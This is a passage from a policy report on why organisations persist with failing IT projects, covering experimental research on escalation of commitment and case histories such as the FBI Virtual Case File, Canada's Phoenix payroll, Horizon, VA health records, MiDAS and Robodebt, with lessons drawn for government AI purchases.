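Here *F*₁ is a manager's original belief about one specific thing, such as market share, and *F*₂ is the updated belief. *N* is the new information, and *V* is the manager's original opinion of the project as a whole. The weights *a* and *b* reflect how reliable the new information and the original belief are. In unbiased updating, *c* is zero.

Suppose two officials expected the claims software to reach 95% accuracy, but a test shows 85%. If they trust the test and their forecast equally, both should now expect 90%. If the official who liked the project more from the start now expects 93%, enthusiasm has distorted that official's reading of the evidence.

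Biyalogorsky and colleagues found that this kind of distortion was the main cause of escalation. Managers who had no part in the launch decision still escalated if they had started with a good opinion of the product. Replacing the official who signed the contract may therefore not be enough to prevent escalation at an agency, because the successor can pick up the same optimism from the original business case.

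An agency can run a crude version of this check on itself by having the project team write down its forecast before each test, so that anyone can later compare the forecasts with the scores. Uncertainty should produce errors in both directions. A team that predicts 95% three times and gets 88% each time has not been updating its forecasts enough.

### Remedies tested in experiments

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five decision aids on senior executives, who tended to stick with a failing new product. The two that worked best were committing the executives at launch to a stopping rule set for them, and bringing in a new decision-maker to choose whether to stop or continue. Better information and stopping rules that the executives wrote themselves did little to reduce the bias towards continuing.

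The weak effect of information is a problem for agencies that rely on progress reports. In *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, Pala, Vriens and Vennix summarise Boulding and colleagues' explanation that managers distort new information to justify their existing commitments. The two successful aids work because they depend less on how the original manager interprets the evidence.

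Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six techniques for reducing commitment to failing projects and found that three helped: making a bad outcome less threatening, having people set minimum targets that would lead to a change of policy if missed, and telling people that others would judge them on how they made the decision. Asking people to write out the advantages and disadvantages of each option did not help. Holding people accountable for the outcome increased their commitment, which fits the idea that people under threat defend their earlier choices.

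However, the findings on accountability have not replicated well. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, followed the original procedure as closely as they could but did not get the same results. They then tried a stronger form of accountability in a second experiment, but the replication as a whole still failed. Judging officials on the quality of their decisions may be sensible for other reasons, but there is no solid evidence that it makes them stop failing projects sooner.

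The evidence for minimum targets is stronger but not entirely consistent. Simonson and Staw's participants set their own targets and invested less after bad news, while Boulding and colleagues' executives got little benefit from rules they had written themselves. It is safer for someone outside the project to set the target. In a government purchase, this could be the budget office or an evaluator named in the contract.

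Even a target set from outside can backfire when a project narrowly misses it. Liang gave 128 business students a case about a company making car valves. A new product's market share was 25.25% in its first year and 23.75% in its second, well short of the company's goal. Some participants also had a rule to stop if the share fell below 25%.

Participants with the stopping rule saw the results as less negative and were more likely to continue the product. Among those who had not been responsible for the launch, people with the rule rated the attainability of the company's goal at 5.6 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.5 for people without it. Liang argues that participants treated the stopping rule as a separate, easier goal, which the product had almost reached. New decision-makers were more willing than the original ones to stop when there was no rule, but the rule made them more likely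 to continue too.

Liang's participants could still do as they liked after the product missed the target, so the experiment tests a rule that nobody enforces. An agency is in a similar position if its contract states an accuracy threshold but no consequence for missing it. If the claims software scores 91% against a requirement of 92%, the team will say that it is almost there, and they can reasonably argue that sampling error could explain the shortfall. The contract can set out what happens in such a case before anyone knows the score. For example, it might allow one retest on a fresh sample of claims and end the purchase if the software fails again.

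Changing the decision-maker also has some support outside the laboratory. In *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested the idea in a working organisation because most earlier evidence came from students. They found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone other than the original decision-maker, but did not find that lowering the risk of project failure reduced escalation.

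Pala and colleagues provide rare evidence of how large such effects can be. Their participants, also students, could invest up to €1 million in a supermarket's discount strategy and initially chose about €760,000 on average. After bad results, those without any aid invested €624,000, compared with €489,000 for those given a list of important business factors and €433,000 for those given a diagram of how the factors affect each other. The diagram therefore cut investment by about 31% compared with no aid, though it did not do significantly better than the list.

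Even the unaided students cut their spending by almost a fifth after the bad news. Escalation in such experiments often means reducing an investment too little rather than raising it. A government agency does the equivalent when it renews a disappointing contract on slightly smaller terms.

Because these experiments assign participants at random, they can show what caused a difference between groups, which surveys and case studies can't do. But a participant who stops an imaginary project doesn't face a supplier threatening to appeal, a minister who announced the system, or a backlog of claims. Boulding and colleagues studied senior executives, which makes their results more convincing for real organisations, but those executives were still making decisions about a hypothetical product in an afternoon.

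### How common escalation is in software projects

Keil and colleagues sought evidence from real projects by surveying information systems auditors. They chose auditors because project managers would be reluctant to discuss their own failures. In the main survey, they wrote to 2,231 members of a US professional association and received 579 replies (26%). About 15% of the respondents worked in government.

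The survey defined escalation as a troubled project continuing to receive resources although the auditor thought it should have been stopped or redirected. Keil and colleagues estimated how common this was from the 361 respondents with experience of at least three years and five projects. On average, these auditors counted 1.92 cases among their last five projects, or 38%. They put the share at 30% for all the projects in their careers and 38% for software projects in general. Keil and colleagues concluded that 30% to 40% of projects escalate to some degree.

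The three answers agree closely, but they come from the same people and may share the same errors. The estimate may be too high if organisations send auditors to their most troubled projects, or too low if organisations that employ such auditors manage projects better than most. An auditor who knows that a project ended badly may also wrongly remember having doubted it earlier.

Escalation lasted 21 months on average. At the claims software's fee of $4 million a year, keeping a failed system that long would cost $7 million and yield only $3.5 million in benefits.

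Keil and colleagues also compared escalated projects with a second group. Of the escalated projects, 23% were completed and successful, compared with 84% of the others. Among projects that exceeded their budgets, the average overrun was 156% for escalated projects and 18% for the rest. These differences are weak evidence of how much damage escalation does, because the researchers had asked for a second group of projects that ran so smoothly that the auditor never considered stopping them.

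Of the projects that an auditor had thought needed stopping or redirecting, 23% succeeded. Some may have succeeded because managers did redirect them. In other cases, people were probably right to persist despite the auditor's view.

The auditors also answered questions about how the main decision-maker had behaved. Keil and colleagues used the answers to see which explanations best distinguished escalated projects from smooth ones. In the table below, an odds ratio of 4 means that the odds that a project was in the escalated group were four times as high when the factor was fully present. All the figures are adjusted for project size.

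| Factor reported by the auditor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker argued that the project was too near completion to stop | 21.3 | 8.1 to 53.8 |
| Decision-maker hid or softened bad news | 7.3 | 2.5 to 21.1 |
| Decision-maker cited past spending as a reason to continue | 4.2 | 2.1 to 8.2 |
| Decision-maker's interests conflicted with the organisation's | 3.7 | 1.2 to 11.5 |
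| Decision-maker would lose face if the project stopped | 3.6 | 1.5 to 8.4 |
| Decision-maker had started or repeatedly supported the project | 1.2 | 0.5 to 2.8 |

The way the researchers chose the projects probably inflates the very high figure for nearness to completion. People cite past spending or argue that a project has come too far to quit only when someone has suggested quitting, which rarely happens when a project is going smoothly. The low figure for personal support doesn't refute Staw, because managers also champion projects that go well, and an auditor can't observe someone's private need for justification.

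The concealment of bad news matters most for how an agency designs its reviews, because it can't stop a failing system if the people who know about the failure don't report it. Keil and colleagues recommend early-warning systems and conditions for termination set at the start of the project. They also warn that an organisation that cancels at the first sign of trouble will lose projects that would eventually have succeeded. Cancelling too early was the more expensive mistake for the claims software in Section 2.

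### How organisations withdraw

Researchers call the reverse process de-escalation, in which an organisation redirects or abandons a failing project. Keil and Robey (1999), in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, interviewed 42 auditors about how de-escalation happens. In most cases, a senior manager, internal auditor, outside consultant or similar person triggered it. The organisation then managed its existing resources better or changed how much it was spending. No single factor turned projects around every time.

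This agrees with the experiments on new decision-makers, although it relies on accounts from auditors, who may overrate their own role. It suggests that an agency should give someone outside the project both the test results and the power to act on them.

Montealegre and Keil studied the best-known case, the automated baggage system at Denver International Airport. The city wanted computer-controlled carts to carry bags throughout its new airport. The system didn't work in time, and the airport could not open without some way to move luggage. Each day of delay cost the city about $1 million.

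Montealegre and Keil divided Denver's withdrawal from its automated airport baggage system into four phases. Pan, Pan and Newman list these as recognising the problem, re-examining the original plan, searching for an alternative and carrying out an exit. The city brought in a German consultancy, Logplan, to review the system. In August 1994, Mayor Wellington Webb ordered a low-tech backup, according to a newspaper report cited in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses*. The airport opened in February 1995, sixteen months late, with the automated system serving only part of it.

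Once Denver accepted the problem, it could install a working system within months because airports already knew how to move bags with tugs and carts. Many AI buyers have no such fallback. A benefits agency whose experienced claims officers have retired may get through the first two phases and then find no alternative to switch to. Pan, Pan and Newman doubt that smaller projects pass through the phases so neatly. They studied a project at a British utility company that managers first turned around and later abandoned, after a sudden drop in demand made them reconsider whether it was viable.

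*Escalation and De-Escalation of Commitment to Information Systems Projects* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2006) traces the steps in more detail in a smaller public case. A UK local council serving about 221,000 people wanted to buy goods and services electronically. The researchers interviewed 17 people, some more than once, and read the council's project records. The council hired an outside contractor in January 2001, with a budget of £150,000 and a year to finish.

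By March, staff were complaining that the software was poor, and the contractor that staff kept changing their minds. By May, the number of changes requested at each design meeting had risen from 25 to almost 50, partly because an audit had forced the council to rewrite its purchasing policies. In July, the contractor asked for another £150,000 to redesign the software. The council's steering committee paid, although staff argued that the contractor was charging them to fix its own mistakes.

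The project collapsed again in November. Staff refused to take part and proposed buying a ready-made purchasing module for the council's existing finance system. The project manager found the idea unimaginable "with all the resources invested", and the committee promised a further £100,000. By then the council had committed £400,000.

In December, a staff member bypassed the committee and went to the E-Envoy, the senior councillor in charge of online government. Committee members had met the E-Envoy every two months and never mentioned a critical problem. The E-Envoy halted development at once, then brought the staff and the contractor together and promised that nobody would be punished, and people began to admit their mistakes. In June 2002, the team cut the first stage from eight departments to three and limited it to ordering and delivery. That stage went live in August, eight months late.

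In a companion paper, *Escalation and De-Escalation of Commitment to Information Technology Projects*, Pan and colleagues describe this as people giving up one commitment and forming another. The case also fits parts of the experimental evidence. Bad news didn't reach the top until someone spoke out. Removing the threat of punishment, one of Simonson and Staw's successful techniques, seems to have made people more honest.

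But the E-Envoy was not a neutral new decision-maker. The E-Envoy championed the council's whole online programme, wanted to succeed "at whatever cost", and told the researchers that the project had been too close to completion to give up. The researchers count the case as a successful turnaround, and it may have been one. However, their fieldwork ended in the month the first stage went live, so they could not follow how the system performed afterwards. They also report no comparison between the cost of finishing the software and the cost of the ready-made module, which the council needed in November 2001.

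## Large public IT projects that were cancelled late, rescued or never left

National governments have had the same trouble as the UK council in Section 3, with systems that cost hundreds or thousands of times as much. Auditors have recorded much of what officials knew and when. The five systems in this section were ordinary software, not AI, when governments bought them, but the agencies faced the same decision as an AI buyer whose system underperforms. Their choice depended a lot on whether anything else could do the work.

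### The FBI's Virtual Case File

In June 2001, the FBI hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to improve the software that agents used to manage investigations. The work had a budget of $119.2 million and was part of a wider modernisation project called Trilogy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI decided that a better interface for its old Automated Case Support system would not be enough. It asked SAIC to build a completely new system, the Virtual Case File, and to deliver it sooner.

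The first clear warning came in December 2002, when the Justice Department's inspector general criticised the FBI's management of IT projects. Washington Technology's *Justice IG report faults FBI IT management* (2002) reports that the bureau had documented its databases so poorly that Trilogy, its IT modernisation project, was falling further behind. SAIC delivered a first version of the Virtual Case File on time in December 2003. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005) reports that the FBI rejected it because it was not a functional system and did not meet the requirements.

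The FBI took another sixteen months to cancel the project. In June 2004, it announced a test of a much smaller prototype. The New York Sun's *FBI Knew Flaws Of VCF Software But Pushed On* describes a confidential report by congressional investigators, who found that officials had identified 400 problems by 2004 and never told the contractor. Officials also went ahead with $17 million of testing that December, although it was already clear that they would have to scrap the software. Route Fifty's *Senators fume as FBI admits Trilogy foul-ups* (2005) reported that the FBI told senators in February 2005 that the project had probably failed. The FBI scrapped the $170 million project that April, including $105 million of unusable code, according to *Who Killed the Virtual Case File?* (2005).

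The FBI urgently needed a new system, which made it hard to stop the project, and because it had changed the design itself, it could not easily blame the contractor, SAIC, alone. The inspector general recommended that future contracts include defined requirements, progress milestones and penalties. The FBI was able to cancel the replacement because agents were still using the old system and paper files. These were so poor that the inspector general saw a risk to national security, but they allowed investigations to continue.

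The next attempt, Sentinel, began in 2006 with a six-year, $305 million contract for Lockheed Martin, according to Government Executive's *Review of FBI tech project finds millions in questionable expenses* (2006). Lockheed was to deliver it in four phases. According to the inspector general's later reports, the FBI halted Lockheed's work in 2010 after two phases and finished the rest itself, with a smaller team that built and tested the software in short cycles. Agents got Sentinel in July 2012, about two and a half years late but within a revised budget of $451 million. Sentinel in 2010 had looked rather like the Virtual Case File in 2004, but this time continuing was the right decision. The FBI had changed who did the work and how, and it already had two working phases to build on.

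### Canada's Phoenix payroll

Canada's government decided in 2009 to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) gives the budget as C$310 million, half of it for the new software, Phoenix. The government expected to save C$70 million a year, largely by replacing about 1,200 pay advisors' jobs with 550 jobs at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

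Before introducing Phoenix, the department in charge began transferring the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a centre in Miramichi in 2012, and many experienced advisors did not go with it. Each advisor had handled 184 employees' files before the move and was expected to handle 200 after it and 400 once Phoenix arrived. In July 2015, each was handling about 150. At that rate, the centre's 460 advisors could manage 69,000 files, but they already had 92,000 and were due to receive another 92,000. Nobody revised the forecast or hired more advisors.

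The software was also in trouble. IBM, the supplier, had estimated in 2012 that it would cost C$274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives running the project removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, rather than ask for more money. In June 2015, they cancelled the only pilot because the system had major defects and there was no time to reschedule without delaying the launch. The defects were a very bad reason to cancel, since the purpose of a pilot is to find them.

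In February 2016, the consultancy Gartner advised the government to start with a few departments and run the old system in parallel. This was already hard to do. In January, officials from the department had told more than 30 senior colleagues that it lacked the money and pay advisors to keep the old system going. The old software still worked, but the department had given up much of what it needed to run it. Phoenix went live for 34 departments and agencies on 24 February and for the other 67 on 21 April.

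Only three executives could have stopped the launch, and the department's most senior official heard about Phoenix only from them. On 18 February they told him it was ready, without mentioning the serious problems they knew about. Fourteen departments and agencies had raised concerns, but their heads had no say in the decision. A supposedly independent reviewer interviewed only people who worked on the project, from a list the executives had approved. The auditors in Section 3's survey often reported this kind of concealment in escalated projects. The Auditor General, however, doubted that the executives fully understood the problems.

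About 51% of employees had an error in their pay on one payday in April 2017, a year after the Phoenix pay system launched. By that June, the government had more than C$520 million of pay errors to correct. The Auditor General concluded that Phoenix had so far been less efficient and more expensive than the system it replaced.

### England's National Programme for IT

England's Department of Health launched the National Programme for IT in 2002, mainly to give every National Health Service (NHS) patient an electronic care record. In 2003 and 2004, it signed five ten-year contracts worth about £5 billion with four suppliers, according to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011). The department said that it paid for a system only after the hospital or other NHS body receiving it had confirmed that it worked, but this was not enough to make the programme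 cheap to leave.

The National Audit Office warned in 2006 that the record systems would be late. Accenture, the first company to leave, was losing money on its two regions and agreed that year to hand them to Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC). The Independent reported that Accenture kept £110 million of the £173 million it had received and returned the rest. CSC took over at the original price, so the exit cost the department little at the time, but it left the department with three suppliers instead of four.

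Leaving the contract with Fujitsu, which covered the South of England, cost much more. The two sides negotiated for ten months over work that Fujitsu called new and the department called repairs needed to make the system fit for purpose. Williamson predicted this kind of dispute over gaps in a contract. The department terminated the contract in May 2008, having paid £71 million of a possible £1.1 billion.

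Eight hospital trusts were already using Fujitsu's system, and switching it off would have put patients at risk. Fujitsu was no longer bound by the contract's prices, and its charges for running those sites doubled. It received £80 million in the twelve months before BT took over, more than it had earned in the four years before the termination.

Before terminating Fujitsu's contract, the department had estimated that CSC could do the work for £119 million less than Fujitsu's latest offer. It eventually chose BT, because only BT had experience running the software that the eight trusts used. The department had no market prices for comparison, so it hired Gartner to review BT's £278 million proposal for those sites, and negotiated about £40 million off. Later changes raised the price to £257 million. BT's average price for new hospital sites in the South, before a rebate, was 47% higher than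 in London, though BT said it was delivering the system differently.

Then there was the legal dispute. The department had spent £31.5 million on lawyers by 2013, according to UK Parliament's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013). In 2018, Digital Health's *Department close to settling 10-year NPfIT legal battle with Fujitsu* (2018) reported that the department had paid Fujitsu £65 million and agreed to pay about £400 million more. The terms were confidential, so the second figure is uncertain. If it is roughly right, the settlement cost over six times what the department had paid Fujitsu before ending the contract. Payment on delivery had limited what the department spent on a failing system, but it did little to limit the cost of leaving. (Indiana's dispute with IBM over a cancelled welfare contract also took about a decade.)

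The department never managed to leave CSC. In November 2009, CSC's new record system, Lorenzo, had 3,128 known defects against a contractual limit of 700. The department responded by opening negotiations. These were still going on in 2011, when it conceded that ending the contract might cost more than completing it. UK Parliament's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) also criticises the department for not telling MPs about a £200 million advance payment to CSC in April 2011.

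The department had also weakened its own position by promising CSC that 160 trusts in the North and Midlands would take the new system, but it could not supply that many. In 2013, it expected to pay about £572 million for Lorenzo at 22 trusts, or £26 million each. The government had announced in September 2011 that it would dismantle the programme, but the contracts carried on separately. The NHS kept the parts of the programme that worked, including a broadband network and a system for sharing X-rays.

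### The Post Office's Horizon system

The Horizon system runs the tills and accounts of UK post offices. The Post Office signed the contract for it with Fujitsu's UK business in July 1999. Faults in the software made some branches' accounts look short of money. The Post Office demanded repayment from the people who ran those branches and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. *The Fujitsu Post Office Contract*, a history of the case by the procurement data firm Stotles, reports more than 900 wrongful convictions.

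Computer Weekly published the branch managers' complaints in 2009. According to the same history, a 2014 review by the accounting firm Deloitte found that branch records could be altered remotely, which undermined the assumption that only a branch's own staff could have caused a shortfall. In 2019, a High Court judge ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". According to a committee transcript published by UK Parliament, Fujitsu later admitted that the system had bugs from the start and that the company had helped with the prosecutions.

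For years, the Post Office did not try to leave Horizon because it insisted that the system was reliable. When it did want to leave, it had no alternative ready. A Post Office notice shows that it added a process for accessing the Fujitsu intellectual property it needed to exit, along with help transferring the work to a new supplier, only in 2021, 22 years into the contract. It then tried to build its own replacement, due by March 2024. The estimated cost rose from £200 million to as much as £2 billion, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*. The Post Office abandoned that project and began a £492 million procurement for outside suppliers, as TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* reported.

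Meanwhile, the Post Office extended Fujitsu's contract to March 2026 and then to March 2027. In its official notice of the latest extension, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), it argued that it could not simply hand Horizon to another company because the platform uses outdated programming languages and combines five systems, covering services from banking to mail. It also warned of "sunk costs" from changing supplier, but its examples, the costs of running two systems at once and of moving between them, are switching costs, which it was right to count.

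The Post Office justified the latest extension, worth £41 million, partly by noting that it was only 4.8% of the contract's original £847 million value. But successive changes have brought the total to £2.48 billion. Each extension can look small and sensible when the alternative is closing the tills, so a limit on single extensions does little to stop the total from growing.

In late 2025, the Post Office expected to choose a new supplier to manage Horizon by July 2026, according to The Independent. The switch would end its dependence on Fujitsu while it still relied on the software. The Post Office also warned that the transition might require a further extension of six to twelve months.

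### The US veterans' health record system

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began its fourth attempt to modernise its health record system in 2017, after three had failed, according to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (2026). In 2018, it signed a contract with Cerner, which Oracle later bought. FedScoop reported that the contract had a ceiling of $10 billion, a first term of five years and an option for five more. The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, switched to the new system in October 2020, and problems with the system led VA to order a review of the programme in March 2021.

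VA stopped further installations in April 2023, when the first term was about to end and five sites were using the system. It could have declined the option for a second five years, but it renegotiated the option into five one-year terms, with 28 performance measures and credits (refunds) if Oracle missed them. VA calculated that the new terms would have increased its credits for past outages thirtyfold, according to Healthcare IT News' *VA renews Oracle Cerner EHR modernization contract, with renegotiated terms*.

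Denis McDonough, then VA secretary, told senators that the first one-year term was a chance to test whether the five sites could work, U.S. Medicine reported. Two Republican House chairmen called the structure encouraging but said their main questions about what would change remained unanswered, according to The Spokesman-Review's *VA, Oracle Cerner agree on modified contract for troubled computer system*.

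The new terms let VA leave every year and made poor performance more expensive for Oracle, but they did not commit VA to leaving if performance stayed poor. VA started a limited installation in North Chicago in March 2024 and announced that December that it would resume the rollout, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Most GAO recommendations for VA EHR program remain unfulfilled*. It later used a third one-year option. By August 2026, it had still not fully implemented 14 of GAO's 18 recommendations, which covered costs, scheduling, management, user satisfaction and testing.

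The one-year terms didn't cap the total cost either. In August 2026, VA raised the ceiling of its contract with Oracle from $10 billion to $27 billion, and senators questioned VA and Oracle about the increase on 18 November. *‘I’m not here to declare victory’* (Will, 2026) reports Oracle's explanation that the system now had to serve 195,000 simultaneous users instead of 85,000, and connect to about 190 other systems instead of 60. Oracle said its pricing had not changed. VA said it had planned to take over some of the work but had decided Oracle should keep it. That may well be efficient, but it makes VA more dependent on Oracle.

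GAO put the full cost at $56.5 billion: $37.2 billion to install the system at all 170 sites by 2031 and $19.3 billion to run it for another decade. An independent assessment in 2022 had estimated $49.8 billion, including 15 years of operation, according to Healthcare Dive. The estimate for the whole programme rose by about 13%, far less than the contract's ceiling did, which suggests that $10 billion was never enough for the full job.

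VA told the senators that it had high confidence in its cost figure for installation, which was based on actual costs at existing sites. GAO had been waiting more than a year for the analysis behind VA's estimate. Oliverio (2026) reported in *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* that VA nevertheless plans to double the pace of installation in 2027. Most VA hospitals still use the old system, so VA could stop expanding at fairly low cost, though this gets harder with each hospital it converts.

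### Warnings, authority and fallbacks

| System | First clear warning | Who could stop it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Case File | December 2002, 18 months after the contract | FBI director | Old software and paper files, still in use |
| Phoenix | Mid-2015, about eight months before launch | In practice, three project executives | Old software, but too few staff to run it |
| National Programme for IT | 2006, two to three years after the contracts | Department of Health | Old systems at hospitals that had not switched |
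| Horizon | 2009 in public, ten years after the contract | Post Office | None |
| Veterans' health records | March 2021, five months after the first site opened | VA secretary, annually since 2023 | Old system at hospitals that have not switched |

When agencies were warned does not explain why some abandoned their systems and others kept them. Canada knew about the problems with Phoenix before any employee depended on it for pay, and still launched it. The FBI was slow to act on its warnings but could cancel its entire new system because its agents had never stopped using the old one.

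In both health programmes, the cost of leaving varied by hospital. Hospitals that had not switched could carry on as before, but the Department of Health had to keep paying Fujitsu to run the system at the trusts already using it. An agency that installs a system site by site can therefore stop early at a modest cost, as long as it doesn't shut down the old system everywhere at once.

The power to stop a project was of little use when the person who held it depended on the project's own staff for information. Canada's Auditor General thought independent advice could have changed the decision to launch Phoenix. But such advice has to arrive while the agency still has an alternative. The Department of Health had independent warnings from the National Audit Office and Parliament for years and still could not find an affordable way out of its contract with CSC.

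### How typical these projects are

Most IT projects do not go this badly. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared the budgets and results of 1,471 projects, most of them at US public agencies. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by an average of 200%. This implies that the others finished about 8% under budget on average.

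Later data show an even greater risk of extreme overruns. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,392 projects and found that overruns follow a power law, so very large overruns are much more common than a bell curve would predict, and the average of past projects is a poor guide to the next one. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, 2023) gives a mean cost overrun of 73% for IT projects. About 18% of them overran by at least 50%, and the average overrun in that group was 447%.

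By this standard, the FBI's Trilogy project was bad but not extreme, since its funding rose by 53%, from $380 million to $581 million. Phoenix might hardly have counted as an overrun at launch, because the executives had cut its functions to fit the budget. The forecast cost of the National Programme for IT fell from £12.7 billion in 2008 to £11.4 billion in 2011, but so did the number of hospitals and other organisations due to receive a system. Overrun statistics can therefore miss a project that delivers much less than planned for about the planned price.

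The five histories can't show how often a feature such as a missing fallback leads to failure, because auditors and journalists write more about failures than about systems that launched without a pilot or fallback and worked. Some of the warnings also look clearer in hindsight. A two-year delay looks alarming in the history of a failed project, but many successful projects, including Sentinel, have been that late. The histories also don't prove that leaving earlier would have been cheaper in every case, because nobody knows what the alternatives would have cost.

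These projects are better evidence of how particular mistakes raise the cost of leaving, because auditors could often trace what happened and how much money was involved. Phoenix is the closest parallel for AI. The benefits agency in Section 1 may justify its claims software by the savings from employing fewer claims officers, just as Canada justified Phoenix by the savings from employing fewer pay advisors. If the agency lets those officers go on the basis of a forecast, it loses its fallback before it knows whether the software works. Waiting a year would delay the savings but would let the agency measure how many claims each remaining officer can actually handle.

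To avoid doubled charges like Fujitsu's, an AI buyer could negotiate at the start a fixed price for continued service after termination, for as long as the agency needs to move. Promising an AI supplier a minimum number of users is also risky, as the Department of Health found when it could not supply the trusts it had promised. If staff won't use the product, the agency may be the one in breach.

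Other parts of these histories apply less well to AI. Most AI purchases are far smaller than these projects, and an agency can drop a chatbot subscription more easily than a hospital can change its records system. AI errors may also be harder to notice. Canadian employees could see that their pay was wrong, and post office managers knew they had not stolen anything. A disabled person whose claim the software wrongly leaves in the slow queue may never learn that software was involved. The agency can't rely on complaints to reveal such errors, so it has to check a sample of the claims itself.

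## Public AI and algorithmic systems that were withdrawn

Most governments keep no public list of the AI systems they use or have dropped, so researchers studying why agencies withdraw them have had to rely on news reports, court papers and audits. Many of the best-documented failures involved simple automated rules, and several ended only after outsiders exposed them.

### What researchers have counted

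*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab, is the broadest survey of automated decision systems that governments have paused or cancelled. It covers Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States, and includes any technical system that helps or replaces human decision-makers, whether it uses simple rules or machine learning. Between February and September 2020, the researchers asked experts for examples and searched news reports and government documents. They found 61 cases and studied 12 of them closely, interviewing 23 people.

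Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition in cities where the police may never have used it. Of the other 43 systems, governments cancelled three during development, nine after a pilot and 31, or nearly three-quarters, after putting them into use.

| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government concern about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
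| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Supplier stopped offering the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, so it is rarely possible to say that a government dropped a system for inaccuracy alone or illegality alone. Of the 19 cases labelled "legal action", nine were bans passed by city councils and ten were legal challenges, eight of which had succeeded. Cost has no category of its own, although it may have influenced many of the decisions about effectiveness.

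*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) is a later, smaller collection that includes private companies. It covers 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against, 24 of which organisations had abandoned. This 60% share can't be generalised to all contested systems, because the researchers chose cases for their variety and for how much public information existed. They also counted only systems that organisations dropped because of actual or potential harm. This excludes harmless tools that never worked well enough to be useful, which are probably the most common kind of disappointing purchase.

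### Fraud and debt systems in Michigan and Australia

From October 2013, Michigan used software called MiDAS to decide, often with no human involved, whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015 and gave the work back to trained staff. Redden and colleagues attribute the change to pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit.

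Published error rates for MiDAS range from 47.5% to 93%. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a rate of 92%, because a state auditor found that only 8% of appeals had upheld the fraud finding. But people with a good case are more likely to appeal, so appeals exaggerate the error rate. A state review of some of the automated cases in 2016 found a rate of 93%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported that staff had overturned 47.5% of a further 14,454 findings. Even the lowest rate is terrible for a system that accuses people of fraud. All three figures appeared after the automatic decisions had stopped, so none of them can have prompted the exit.

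The agency's practice of spreading a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter caused 72% of the reversals it reported in 2017. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, averaging would make it look as if the worker had earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the weeks of unemployment. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

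Michigan stopped making automatic fraud decisions long before it could stop using MiDAS, the software that made them. Rules set in MiDAS still helped to close fraud investigations between 2020 and 2022, according to a state audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential. The state signed a contract for a replacement in April 2023, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023), and Bridge Michigan put its value at $78 million. The new system now handles employers' taxes, and the agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update* scheduled its benefits functions for later in 2026. If an agency can switch off one harmful function and has staff who can do that part of the work, it can stop the harm without waiting a decade for a new system.

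Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same mistake with annual income. It spread the income that employers had reported to the tax office for each benefit recipient evenly over the year's fortnights, then compared the result with what the recipient had told the benefits agency. Where the figures didn't match, the agency demanded repayment, and the recipient had to prove the debt wrong. Robodebt used an automated rule, not machine learning.

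Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2016 to 2019. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, published a critical report in April 2017, but the government kept raising debts based on averaged income alone until November 2019, when a case was before the Federal Court. Redden and colleagues describe people losing their homes while reviewers, journalists and campaigners kept pointing out the problem. A royal commission examined the scheme's failures in 2023.

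Robodebt and MiDAS failed for nearly the same reason, although Robodebt is usually described as illegal and MiDAS as inaccurate. Both did the arithmetic correctly and would have passed an ordinary software test, because the error only shows up when someone compares the result with what a person actually earned each week or fortnight.

### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. By March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, had found it giving illegal advice, such as that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024), the city responded by telling users not to treat the answers as legal advice, and left the chatbot running. Eric Adams,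 then mayor, promised that the city would fix it.

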